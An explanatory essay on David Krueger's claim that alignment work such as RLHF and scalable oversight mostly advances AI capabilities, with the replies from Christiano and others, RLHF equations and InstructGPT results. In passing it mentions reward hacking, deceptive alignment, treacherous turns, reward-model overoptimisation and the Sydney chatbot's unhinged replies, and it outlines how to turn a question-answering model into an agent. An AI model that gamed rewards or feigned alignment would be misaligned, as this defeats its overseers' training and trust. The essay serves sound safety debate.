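# David Krueger's argument that alignment research mostly advances AI capabilities

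## Alignment, capabilities and human feedback before 2023

David Krueger is a professor of machine learning at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and was formerly at Cambridge. He has argued that much of what his field calls alignment research makes AI systems more useful and easier to sell without making them safe enough to trust. His best documented statement of this argument covers only one research area and includes qualifications. Researchers who built the methods have defended them. The argument partly concerns the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By then, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all using a technique from alignment research to turn language models into assistants.

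*Capabilities* are what an AI system is able to do, whatever it is trying to do. *Alignment* means getting a system to want, or to try, to do what people intend. Many researchers use "alignment" more loosely, for any work that makes a model behave as they would like. Krueger objects to this looser use in a 2026 essay, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, arguing that a model can also fail because it doesn't know how to do a task, which has nothing to do with what it wants.

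His example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. If a prompt listed "Strawberry" with an arrow to "Fraise" and "Orange" with an arrow to "Orange", then ended with "Apple" and an arrow, GPT-3 would most likely supply "Pomme". It could translate, but it did not follow instructions, because OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text from the internet. People had to write a request as the start of a document whose natural continuation was the answer. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that if GPT-3 were asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might go off into gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting the pattern of some random web page.

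Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) gave a working definition of the distinction between capability and alignment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. A model is capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as a few worked examples in the prompt or a modest amount of extra training, gets it to perform well. It is misaligned if it is capable in this sense but still does badly when simply asked to do the task. By that standard, GPT-3 was a capable but misaligned translator. Whatever closes the gap between what a model can do and what it does when asked counts as alignment work, though a customer would just see a better product.

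### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) closed the gap. It trains a model to produce outputs that score highly under a second model, which is fitted to human preferences. Researchers began developing it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to a wide range of requests from OpenAI's customers. The paper's method starts with a pretrained model such as GPT-3 and has three steps.

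**Demonstrations.** People write good answers to a set of prompts, and engineers train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

**Comparisons.** The model produces several responses to one prompt, and a person ranks them. The engineers then fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r_\theta(x,y)$. They choose its parameters $\theta$ to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs of responses that people have ranked:

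$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^{+})-r_\theta(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the response the person preferred and $y^{-}$ is the one they liked less. Ranking $K$ responses to one prompt yields $K(K-1)/2$ such pairs, and the average gives each prompt the same weight however many pairs it yields. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. The loss assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores, an assumption that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. A gap of zero means even odds. A gap of 2 means an 88% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response, so the loss is 0.13 if they did choose it and 2.13 if they chose the other one.

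**Reinforcement learning.** The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model to raise

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to the same response, so the part after the minus sign penalizes drift from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.02, so a response that has become a thousand times more likely than at the start loses about 0.14 points of reward.

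The penalty is there because the reward model only roughly approximates the raters' judgments, and a model trained against it for long enough will find answers that the reward model overrates. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) observed this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained against one while checking with the other. The two reward models agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores.

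None of these steps is specific to safety. The reward model learns whatever the raters prefer, so if they prefer well-organised answers to rambling ones, training makes the answers better organised.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from customers trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website. They used around 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the comparisons (each with four to nine responses to rank) and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The reward models predicted the choices of raters whose rankings were not in their training data about 70% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which raters agreed with one another.

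The main finding was that labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs in 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt.

Later accounts disagree about which 175-billion-parameter model labelers liked less than the small one. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and takes a negative view of this history, quotes the result in *What just happened?* (2026) and wrongly adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ouyang and colleagues state that the two models differ only in InstructGPT's training on their human data, and that labelers still preferred the small model when GPT-3 was given a helpful prompt.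 The mix-up probably comes from the paper's opening chart, which scores every model by how often labelers preferred it to a 175-billion-parameter SFT model.

On Ngo's reading, reinforcement learning made up for a hundredfold difference in size against a model that had already learned from demonstrations. The actual comparison was between a model trained with both demonstrations and reinforcement learning and a larger model trained with neither, so the hundredfold figure does not measure what RLHF added over simple imitation. InstructGPT's win rate against the SFT baseline is a better measure. It was about 73%, so reinforcement learning did help quite a lot.

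OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), said that this fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and argued that it could hardly have taught the model much, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data that went into pretraining. The paper's figures support the claim about compute. Both stages of fine-tuning at the largest size took about 65 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for GPT-3. On the strict definition, then, this was alignment rather than a gain in capability. But Ouyang and colleagues, who were on the alignment team, also observed that RLHF had made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size. They concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, money spent on aligning existing models went further than money spent on training larger ones, in effect treating alignment as a substitute for scale.

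They had a safety reason for caring about usefulness. If alignment makes a model much less capable, a loss researchers call an *alignment tax*, developers will skip it and ship the more capable model. Reinforcement learning initially made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in, though the models still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Bai and colleagues later found a severe tax for small models, but their models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF on tests without worked examples and no worse on tests with them.

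The safety gains were less consistent. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text (21% against 41%). It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful, but it was no better without that instruction, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text. We should expect this from a model that has become better at following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues called this tendency to follow even harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, and said their approach does not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

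### From alignment papers to chatbots

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its paid API in January 2022 and called it the first use of its alignment research in a product. A month earlier, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had described a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited its sources. The researchers trained it on roughly 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, and human judges preferred its best answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. This also counted as alignment work, and Ngo remembers John Schulman, a co-author, reasoning that a model that could look things up would be more honest.

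ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods on slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. One member of the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Not every OpenAI product in this family used all of these methods. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes the data company Scale as saying that text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating demonstrations and highly scored samples, and that only its successor, released the same week as ChatGPT, was a true RLHF model.

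Anthropic and DeepMind took a similar approach. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless, two parts of the company's "helpful, honest, and harmless" scheme. They collected separate comparisons for each goal, including conversations in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, and so trained specifically for harmlessness, which InstructGPT had not done. They wrote that aligned models would probably be "more user-friendly and deployable" than raw ones, and saw little reason to release a model without such training. At DeepMind, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used Anthropic's scheme, with "correct" in place of "honest", for a chatbot called Sparrow. They divided the goals into 23 rules and paid people to try to make Sparrow break them, which it did in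 8% of attempts. The developers of RLHF have argued ever since about whether this work hastened the race between AI companies.

### Scalable oversight

RLHF depends on how well human raters can judge a model's outputs. *Scalable oversight* is the attempt to keep supervision reliable on tasks that people cannot judge well on their own, often by having AI assistants do part of the checking. In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and four colleagues proposed in 2018, people train assistants that help them evaluate the next model.

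Bowman and colleagues tried the most basic version, letting people chat with an unreliable assistant while they answered hard multiple-choice questions. The pairs beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and the same people working unaided by up to 36. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per test and four participants counted on each, but it shows why this work is hard to classify as alignment or capabilities, since a method for supervising a model also got better answers out of it. The paper says such techniques "aim to improve a model's capability and, especially, its alignment". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it is hard, almost by definition, to verify whether a given method has worked, because people struggle to evaluate the tasks involved.

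### Differential progress

Before 2023, a common defence of work like RLHF was *differential progress*, the idea that research advancing both alignment and capabilities can be judged by whether it advances alignment more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, argued against this idea in 2022 with a toy calculation.

Suppose that aligning an AGI (an AI with human-level ability in all areas) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 fall into four pieces of 25 years each. Each piece is serial, meaning that every step depends on the one before it, so extra people wouldn't speed it up. If AGI is 26 years away, four people who start on the long pieces today would finish with a year to spare.

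Now suppose that someone's research would complete all 900 parallel person-years at once, but would also bring AGI two years closer. AGI would then arrive in year 24, and the project would fail because the four serial pieces need 25 years. The differential test would still favor this research, since it completes 90% of the alignment work and uses up less than 8% of the remaining time. Yet the parallel work could have been finished without it. At the original pace, 36 people working through five rounds of five-year pieces would have completed that work within the same 25 years.

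Soares did not conclude that all alignment research that risks advancing capabilities is bad. He was fairly favourable towards theoretical work on the nature of minds and optimisation, even though it might speed up AI, because he thought it was serial work. He considered studying how current models behave closer to parallel work, since any number of people can do it at once. To those who expected many talented researchers to join the field once AGI was near, he replied that they would add parallel labour, which was not in short supply.

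The calculation depends on serial time being the bottleneck. If AGI were 40 years away, or if the long pieces took only ten years, losing the same two years would do no harm. Soares based his expectation of long pieces on analogies, such as Einstein's work on general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, in which finding the right concepts took years. He presented the 25-year figure as part of a toy model, not as an estimate. The two-year acceleration is also an assumption. Applying the argument to a real paper would require evidence that the paper brought AGI closer, and by how much.

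## What Krueger argued in 2023

Krueger earned his PhD at Mila and in 2023 was still at Cambridge, where his seven doctoral students worked mostly on aligning deep-learning systems. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger spent six months helping to establish the UK's AI Safety Institute, which he left in early 2024. He has since founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence.

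Just over five weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krueger gave an interview to the podcast The Inside View. In the highlights, which Trazzi (2023) published as *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions*, he said he did not think alignment could be solved. He expected methods to keep improving, but he thought the bar for existential safety (preventing human extinction or something comparably permanent) was very high and that the field would not reach it. So he thought people would need some way to agree not to pursue a line of development or not to deploy a certain kind of system, which would take support from far beyond those who were already convinced.

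His own research suggests why he thought the bar was so high. In an interview that November for the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023), he described one paper showing that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specify the right one. Another showed that arbitrarily small errors in a reward function can make it unsafe to optimise. These results show that small errors can be disastrous, not that they usually are, but they make it hard to assume that a nearly aligned system is nearly safe.

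Krueger also told Trazzi that he thought most of the risk arose in development and deployment, when a company has to choose between making a system safer and making it perform better. He thought this was a bigger source of risk than underinvestment in safety research, which worries many people. He expected companies to still face that choice however far research had advanced by then. If he is right, the effect of an advance in alignment depends on whether companies use it to get more safety at the same performance or more performance at the same risk.

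None of this makes alignment research a form of capabilities research. Krueger came closer to saying that eighteen days later, about one research area.

### The post on scalable oversight

On 25 January 2023 Krueger posted *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, a short list of bullet points, to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He began by summarising what he took to be the field's default view, that scalable oversight was the only useful work left on *outer alignment* (giving a system the right training objective), but was perhaps not good because it was too much like capabilities research.

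His argument starts from an example that researchers often used to motivate scalable oversight, the "AI CEO". This would be a system that makes decisions too complicated for a person to check. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Society should not aim to build AI CEOs, and should work towards broad agreement against building them.
2. It should aim instead to align AI robustly on simpler tasks, ones that people feel competent to judge by themselves or with conventional tools.
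3. Scalable oversight mainly helps with tasks beyond that limit. (Krueger leaves this step unstated, but the argument needs it.)
4. So, from this point of view, scalable oversight looks "mostly like capabilities research".

The conclusion depends on the first premise. Consider an AI that plans a company's strategy for the next ten years. RLHF works poorly here because raters cannot tell a good plan from one that merely sounds good, which limits what a developer can train the system to do. Scalable oversight would reduce this limitation, but two people who agree on every technical fact could still disagree about whether the research helps safety. Someone who expects companies to use AI strategists regardless will see it as a safety measure, because the alternative is an AI strategist that nobody can supervise, while someone who thinks nobody should build one will see it as removing an obstacle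 that was doing some good.

Krueger also uses "capabilities" in an unusual way. Bowman and colleagues classify research by what it changes in the model, so getting a model to use an ability it already has counts as alignment work. Krueger classifies it by what the change is for, and counts work as capabilities research if it mainly lets AI take on jobs that he thinks it should not have. A researcher could accept that the same experiment is alignment work in the first sense and capabilities research in the second.

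He then qualified the conclusion, allowing that scalable oversight could be justified by the replaceability argument, which holds that if safety researchers don't do the work, someone else will. But he said that people should always treat such arguments with extreme caution. He wrote that there are tipping points at which the argument suddenly stops applying and one person's choice has a large effect on a field's norms. These points differ between kinds of research, so the argument may justify one project but not another. He did not say where the tipping point for scalable oversight was, or how to recognise it.

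He also described a use of scalable oversight that he favoured and called "robustness amplification". People would judge a system's safety twice, once unaided and once with AI help, and deploy it only if they judged it safe both times. The AI's help could therefore block a system but never get one approved that unaided people had rejected. If each check missed 10% of unsafe systems, and the misses were independent, only 1% would pass both. The benefit shrinks if both checks tend to miss the same systems, which seems likely when the same people take part in each. If each check also wrongly rejected 10% of safe systems, again independently, the two together would reject 19% of them. Krueger expected companies to resist this sort of trade-off.

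### The missing base case

Krueger later added a note to the post saying that his main issue with scalable oversight was the chicken-and-egg problem it raises, more than its contribution to capabilities. The argument for safety is "somewhat circular", because people call a system safe on the grounds that the assistant they used to supervise it was safe.

He compared this to a proof by induction, in which a mathematician shows that a statement holds for the number 1, and that whenever it holds for $n$ it also holds for $n+1$. Write $S_n$ for "the $n$th AI system is safe". Scalable oversight tries to establish the step

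$$S_n \Rightarrow S_{n+1},$$

in which people use one safe system to help them train a more capable one. But even a perfect step proves nothing without $S_1$, and Krueger did not think that anyone had yet built a safe assistant to start from.

The step is unlikely to be perfect, either. Even if the first assistant is certainly safe, and each later system has a 99% chance of being safe given that the previous one was, the chance that they are all safe after ten steps is only about 90%.

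A defender could answer that the first assistant can be weak enough for people to check directly. That seems reasonable, but it means starting with the work on simple, checkable tasks that Krueger wanted the field to do first. A defender could also answer that an assistant needn't be trustworthy to be useful. People in Bowman and colleagues' experiment did better with an assistant that they knew to be unreliable. But that assistant made mistakes and wasn't trying to mislead them, and people may find it much harder to catch a system that is.

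The objection would stand even if scalable oversight did nothing for capabilities. So although this is Krueger's best-known statement of the view that alignment work is really capabilities work, his main complaint in it is a different one.

### Replies to the post

The commenter who wrote the longest reply argued that Krueger was criticizing the wrong thing. The commenter said that if Krueger disliked AI doing things that people cannot evaluate, he should worry about companies building larger models, because the danger comes from a system being smart enough to act as a CEO, whether or not anyone gives it the job. The commenter thought that speeding up the scaling of language models was probably harmful. But if companies kept scaling anyway, and could train their models only on feedback signals from the outside world, the commenter expected them to get ever smarter systems that are good at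 predicting and manipulating whatever people measure. The commenter expected this to end in *reward hacking*, where a system scores well by exploiting flaws in the measure, or in *deceptive alignment*, where it behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal.

On this view, making a model of a given size more useful adds little risk, and people in a world with dangerous models will want aligned models to do complicated work that helps them survive. The commenter would not have opposed a norm against using language models for complicated tasks, but telling researchers not to *align* models on such tasks for the sake of that norm seemed "actively counterproductive".

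Krueger called this reasonable but did not think people had to choose between "don't build bigger models" and "don't train models to do complicated things". He expected the two to succeed or fail together, because both depend on whether humanity is worried and coordinated enough to act. That's plausible, but it doesn't address the commenter's worry about what happens if both fail, when research on supervising complicated tasks would matter most.

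He also thought that the training method mattered a lot. Without reinforcement learning or similar training designed to produce agents, he wrote, "you probably don't get agents for a long time (if ever)". Another commenter disagreed and described how to make one out of a system that only answers questions:

1. Connect a program to tools that affect the real world.
2. Ask the system which action would best achieve some goal using those tools.
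3. Carry out the action.
4. Report what happened and ask again.

Krueger replied that he had meant that developers would have to avoid this kind of engineering too. The commenter pointed out that somebody would do it even if he did not. Krueger agreed, writing that a developer who held back would go without agents for a long time, but someone else would get them.

People were soon trying this. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024, mentions AutoGPT as an example of the software that developers add to a language model to make it act as an agent. Seven of the researchers expected the first human-level AI to be much like existing language models with such additions. Krueger, one of the 17, expected it to need many other components that nobody had invented yet.

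A third commenter used the replaceability argument to reach the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that once superhuman supervision becomes practical, any company that wants profits will make it a top priority, and questioned why alignment researchers should work on it now, despite its side effects, and neglect safer areas. The commenter made an exception for supervision aimed at human values, such as judging people's wellbeing. This argument supports Krueger's conclusion without relying on his premise about AI CEOs. But it assumes that companies would develop the supervision in time and with enough care, which defenders of scalable oversight doubt.

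I think the strongest objection to the label came from a commenter who thought people *should* be aiming for AI CEOs, or at least for safety methods that would work on them. Krueger had said that his preferred research on simple tasks would probably require better sample efficiency (learning more from each human judgment), because there isn't enough human labour to align systems robustly otherwise. But a model that learns more from each example is better at learning everything. The commenter said that a "bright light should flash" at this point, and accepted some advance in capabilities as a necessary part of the work, since safety research that avoids it altogether has little connection to machine learning.

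Krueger largely agreed. He answered that the norm should be to do less ambitious things properly, rather than to attempt the most ambitious things possible and then work out how to make them safe. Given this concession, advancing capabilities cannot by itself disqualify research, because the research he recommends does so too. The two kinds of research differ in how ambitious a system they are meant to produce.

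### The effect of a little alignment

On 8 February, two weeks after the post on scalable oversight, Krueger published a note arguing that people should stop using "alignment" as another name for existential safety. One of his reasons was that the case for alignment making the world safer is much weaker "on the margin than in the limit". A perfectly aligned system might help a great deal, but a *moderate* improvement in alignment might mainly cause a large increase in demand for AI.

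This covers alignment research in general, including RLHF. It is also tentative, and it concerns demand for AI rather than capabilities themselves. The note needs a further step to connect demand to capabilities: customers buy more AI, and the money pays for more computing power and researchers, which produce more capable models. Krueger did not spell out that step or estimate its size.

Krueger was wary of dividing research into neat categories. In the comments, he suggested that getting AI systems to do what people want is best called "AI engineering", and he said that machine-learning researchers find it annoying when safety researchers act as if only they care about systems working as intended. He also wrote that the field could not yet cleanly separate technical research on existential safety from other research, and should welcome arguments about the distinction. If so, it is hard to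 estimate with confidence how much alignment research is actually capabilities research.

In his 9 December talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) called the idea about demand the "ditch of danger", meaning the stretch between a system becoming useful and becoming trustworthy. A badly aligned system is not worth deploying, because it doesn't do what its users want. As its alignment improves, it starts doing useful things, though still imperfectly and for reasons that nobody understands. This creates a huge incentive to deploy it before it is trustworthy.

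GPT-3 and InstructGPT fit the first half of this story quite well. OpenAI made InstructGPT, the better-aligned model, the default for its paying customers even though it still made things up. Nobody thinks InstructGPT could have caused a catastrophe, so the example shows how the incentive works but not how bad the consequences could be.

The value of more alignment research, on this view, depends on whether researchers can eventually make AI systems safe. If they can, faster progress might shorten the dangerous period before then. But Krueger had told Trazzi in January that he did not expect the field to get that far. Together, the two claims imply that progress will bring on the dangerous period but not end it, unless something other than alignment stops companies from deploying.

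### A billion dollars against one chance in a million

Krueger explained the incentive by imagining that he could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. He wanted to say he wouldn't do it, but expected that if such systems existed, "we're probably all going to die very quickly".

The developer gains \$1 billion and bears only its own share of the risk. If its owner values their life, and everything else they would lose, at \$10 billion, the expected cost to them is a millionth of that, or \$10,000. To turn the deal down out of self-interest, they would have to value their survival at more than \$1,000 trillion.

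For everyone together, the sum comes out differently. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all means 8,000 expected deaths:

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 8{,}000$$

The billion dollars would cover this only if a life were worth less than \$125,000, even ignoring everyone who might have lived later. Economists call harm that falls on other people an *externality*. The usual remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it afterwards. That cannot work if the harm is extinction, so any rule would have to apply before deployment.

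Krueger's numbers do not support "very quickly", however. If each gamble had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, it would take about 693,000 independent gambles to make extinction as likely as not. At a billion dollars each, they would bring in more than six years of world economic output. If the chance were one in a thousand, 693 gambles would be enough. The example shows why a selfish developer would accept a risk that society should refuse, but how soon that leads to disaster depends on a probability that Krueger chose for illustration.

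In the same talk, Krueger said he disliked the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a company can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. Researchers had begun to speak of a *negative* tax when alignment training improved performance, as it did for the larger models that Bai and colleagues tested. Krueger replied that many of the costs come from finding out whether a system is safe, and that test scores don't measure those costs.

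His main example was keeping people involved in decisions. Some opponents of a pause in AI development warn of a *hardware overhang*, in which computing power accumulates during the pause and progress jumps when it ends. Krueger thought a "human out of the loop overhang" would be much larger. An organisation may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI system could act in milliseconds. A week contains about 600 million milliseconds. That ratio exaggerates the difference, since an AI would need many steps to replace one such decision, but a company that insisted on human review could still fall far behind one that did not.

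Krueger argued that even full alignment would leave a problem, because a system has to be aligned with somebody. He asked his audience to imagine everyone waking up a thousand times smarter, and then only Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, waking up a million times smarter. He compared the first case to AI that obeys all its users, which might lead to something like anarchy, although he allowed that norms might adapt if the change came smoothly. The second case was like AI that obeys its developer, which would concentrate power enormously. He concluded that more technical work should support governance, and that humanity might have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

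### The general claim

Krueger did not claim in any of these statements that *most* alignment research mainly advances capabilities. He said in January that one area mostly looks that way if society should not build AI CEOs, and in February that moderate progress in alignment might mainly increase demand. He may have gone further on Twitter, where by May 2024 he described himself as more active than on the forums. However, no post of his there about RLHF or product work has turned up.

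In 2023, a survey of more than 250 papers on RLHF criticized the method more directly. Its summary, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, notes that Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper behind the method, had described RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. The summary says RLHF instead seems to have undergone "a sort of 'capabilities capture'", in which its effects on capabilities have become more prominent than its effects on safety.

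## How the developers of these methods replied, 2023–2024

The direct replies to Krueger came from commenters under his posts. The researchers who had developed RLHF and scalable oversight answered other people who made much the same charge. Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI at the start of 2021 and was at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, addressed critics across the AI safety community. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, answered interviewers. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, explained why he had moved to the UK AI Safety Institute.

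Christiano posted *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* on 25 January 2023, the same day as Krueger's post on scalable oversight. The essay doesn't mention Krueger, but it answers a charge close to the one he made two weeks later, that work like RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable and so brings dangerous capabilities closer.

### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Since 2015, Christiano had thought that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a model's actions and train it on their evaluations. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do irreversible harm (a *treacherous turn*). He had possible fixes in mind, such as *iterated amplification*, in which people use AI assistants to split up a hard question and then train a new model on the combined answer. But before 2017,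 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought the basic strategy would fail because human judgments cost too much, and they weren't interested in fixing its deeper problems. Every fix also needed the same machinery as the basic version, so he built that first.

He said this let researchers watch the method fail instead of arguing about how it would fail, and gave them practice in turning theory into working systems. Debate and recursive reward modelling could also build directly on it, he said. He disliked the alternative, a field that avoids any problem whose solution would make AI useful.

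Christiano thought each RLHF project needed an argument that it addressed an important failure before it counted as alignment research. Such failures included rare but disastrous errors and wrong answers that human overseers can't detect. He also conceded that if the whole approach cannot work, that would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF", because most of the benefits would not be real. Whether it can work is probably his deepest disagreement with Krueger, who had said earlier that month that he did not think alignment could be solved. Christiano thought that most of the known difficulties start at some unknown point above human level. He thought existing arguments made deceptive alignment plausible but could not justify 90% confidence in it.

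### Would imitation have done as well?

Christiano's main answer on the downsides was that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In a comment on the essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he was very confused by this, because ChatGPT had just become a huge success and he thought RLHF was roughly the only thing that distinguished it from GPT-3.

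Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3. He said ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users, made it easy to access, and released it to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

The InstructGPT experiments provide a partial test. In *What just happened?*, Ngo cites the small model's win over GPT-3 as evidence against Christiano, but InstructGPT's 73% win rate against a model that had only imitated demonstrations is more relevant. That gap is larger than "nearly as well" suggests.

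Ngo also reports that Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluator METR, cautioned that the result is probably overfitted because OpenAI trained the model against its labelers. OpenAI had its labelers rank outputs for training and then compare the finished models. According to lecture slides from Princeton University, OpenAI also used different annotators, whom it had not screened, for evaluation. This and the reward models' success in predicting new raters' choices suggest that InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of a few people. But it may still have learned what looks good in a quick comparison, which isn't necessarily what makes a product useful.

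Habryka saw another test in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began producing unhinged replies. He cited the writer Gwern's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". Someone replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways some older models without RLHF did not. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones.

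If that guess is right, preference tests on ordinary requests understate RLHF's value to a company, which has to worry about a chatbot's worst answers before releasing it. The part of RLHF that looks most like safety work might then have helped sales the most.

### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano thought others were certain to develop RLHF eventually, because its commercial value rises as models improve. He thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety and would probably have avoided working on it if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

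Habryka also pointed out that no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, whose staff overlapped heavily with OpenAI's. DeepMind's Sparrow, an apparent counterexample, was led by Irving, who had earlier started the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models. It is therefore weak evidence of what people with no connection to this group would have done.

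The replaceability argument also reduces the credit that Christiano can claim. One commenter said that if others would have done the work anyway, it must have been neutral. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of work in most of science and engineering. That's a good answer, but it applies to the harms too. If he brought RLHF forward by two years, he brought forward both the research that builds on it and the products, so the defence depends on what alignment researchers did with the extra time.

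Paul Christiano found one argument against the impact of his work most compelling. Most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3 and only seemed to start working later, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something better suited to small models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

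### Days or months

Habryka's first estimate was that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra \$10 billion of investment. Christiano found this unreasonable at first, so Habryka set out his reasoning:

1. Total investment in AI is somewhere between \$200 billion and \$500 billion a year.
2. It can vary by about half from one year to another.
3. About half of that variation, or \$50–125 billion, depends on which products succeed.
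4. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of this to be worth \$10 billion.

Once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he was happy to accept an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that the ChatGPT release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

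In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

Once they had put numbers on the effect, they disagreed about whether it was a few days or a couple of months. These numbers are guesses from early in the AI boom. Ngo cites a later estimate that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT caused even a small part of that, the \$10 billion estimate was too low. Habryka also worried about Google and Microsoft joining a race, which could make regulation harder even if it saved little time.

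### Overhang

Christiano also expected that, even if RLHF did speed up AI progress, other effects would cancel most of the benefit of a delay. Without RLHF, he wrote, people would underestimate what AI systems could do, and progress would be slower at first and then more abrupt when they found out. The unused ability would be an *overhang*, like the hardware overhang that opponents of a pause warn of. He made a similar point about spending. He preferred a world where training the first transformative AI costs \$10 billion to one where it costs \$1 billion, because a developer that starts out spending less has more room to scale up suddenly.

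Suppose that avoiding RLHF would have delayed the boom by 12 months, and that a later rush would have made up nine of them. Dangerous AI would arrive three months later, but the last stage before it would go faster. Christiano thought this was a bad trade because he expected most effective safety work to happen near the end, when researchers can study systems that show reward hacking or deception. In a toy calculation, Soares assumed nearly the opposite, that the crucial work is slow and has to start early, in which case three more months could matter a great deal.

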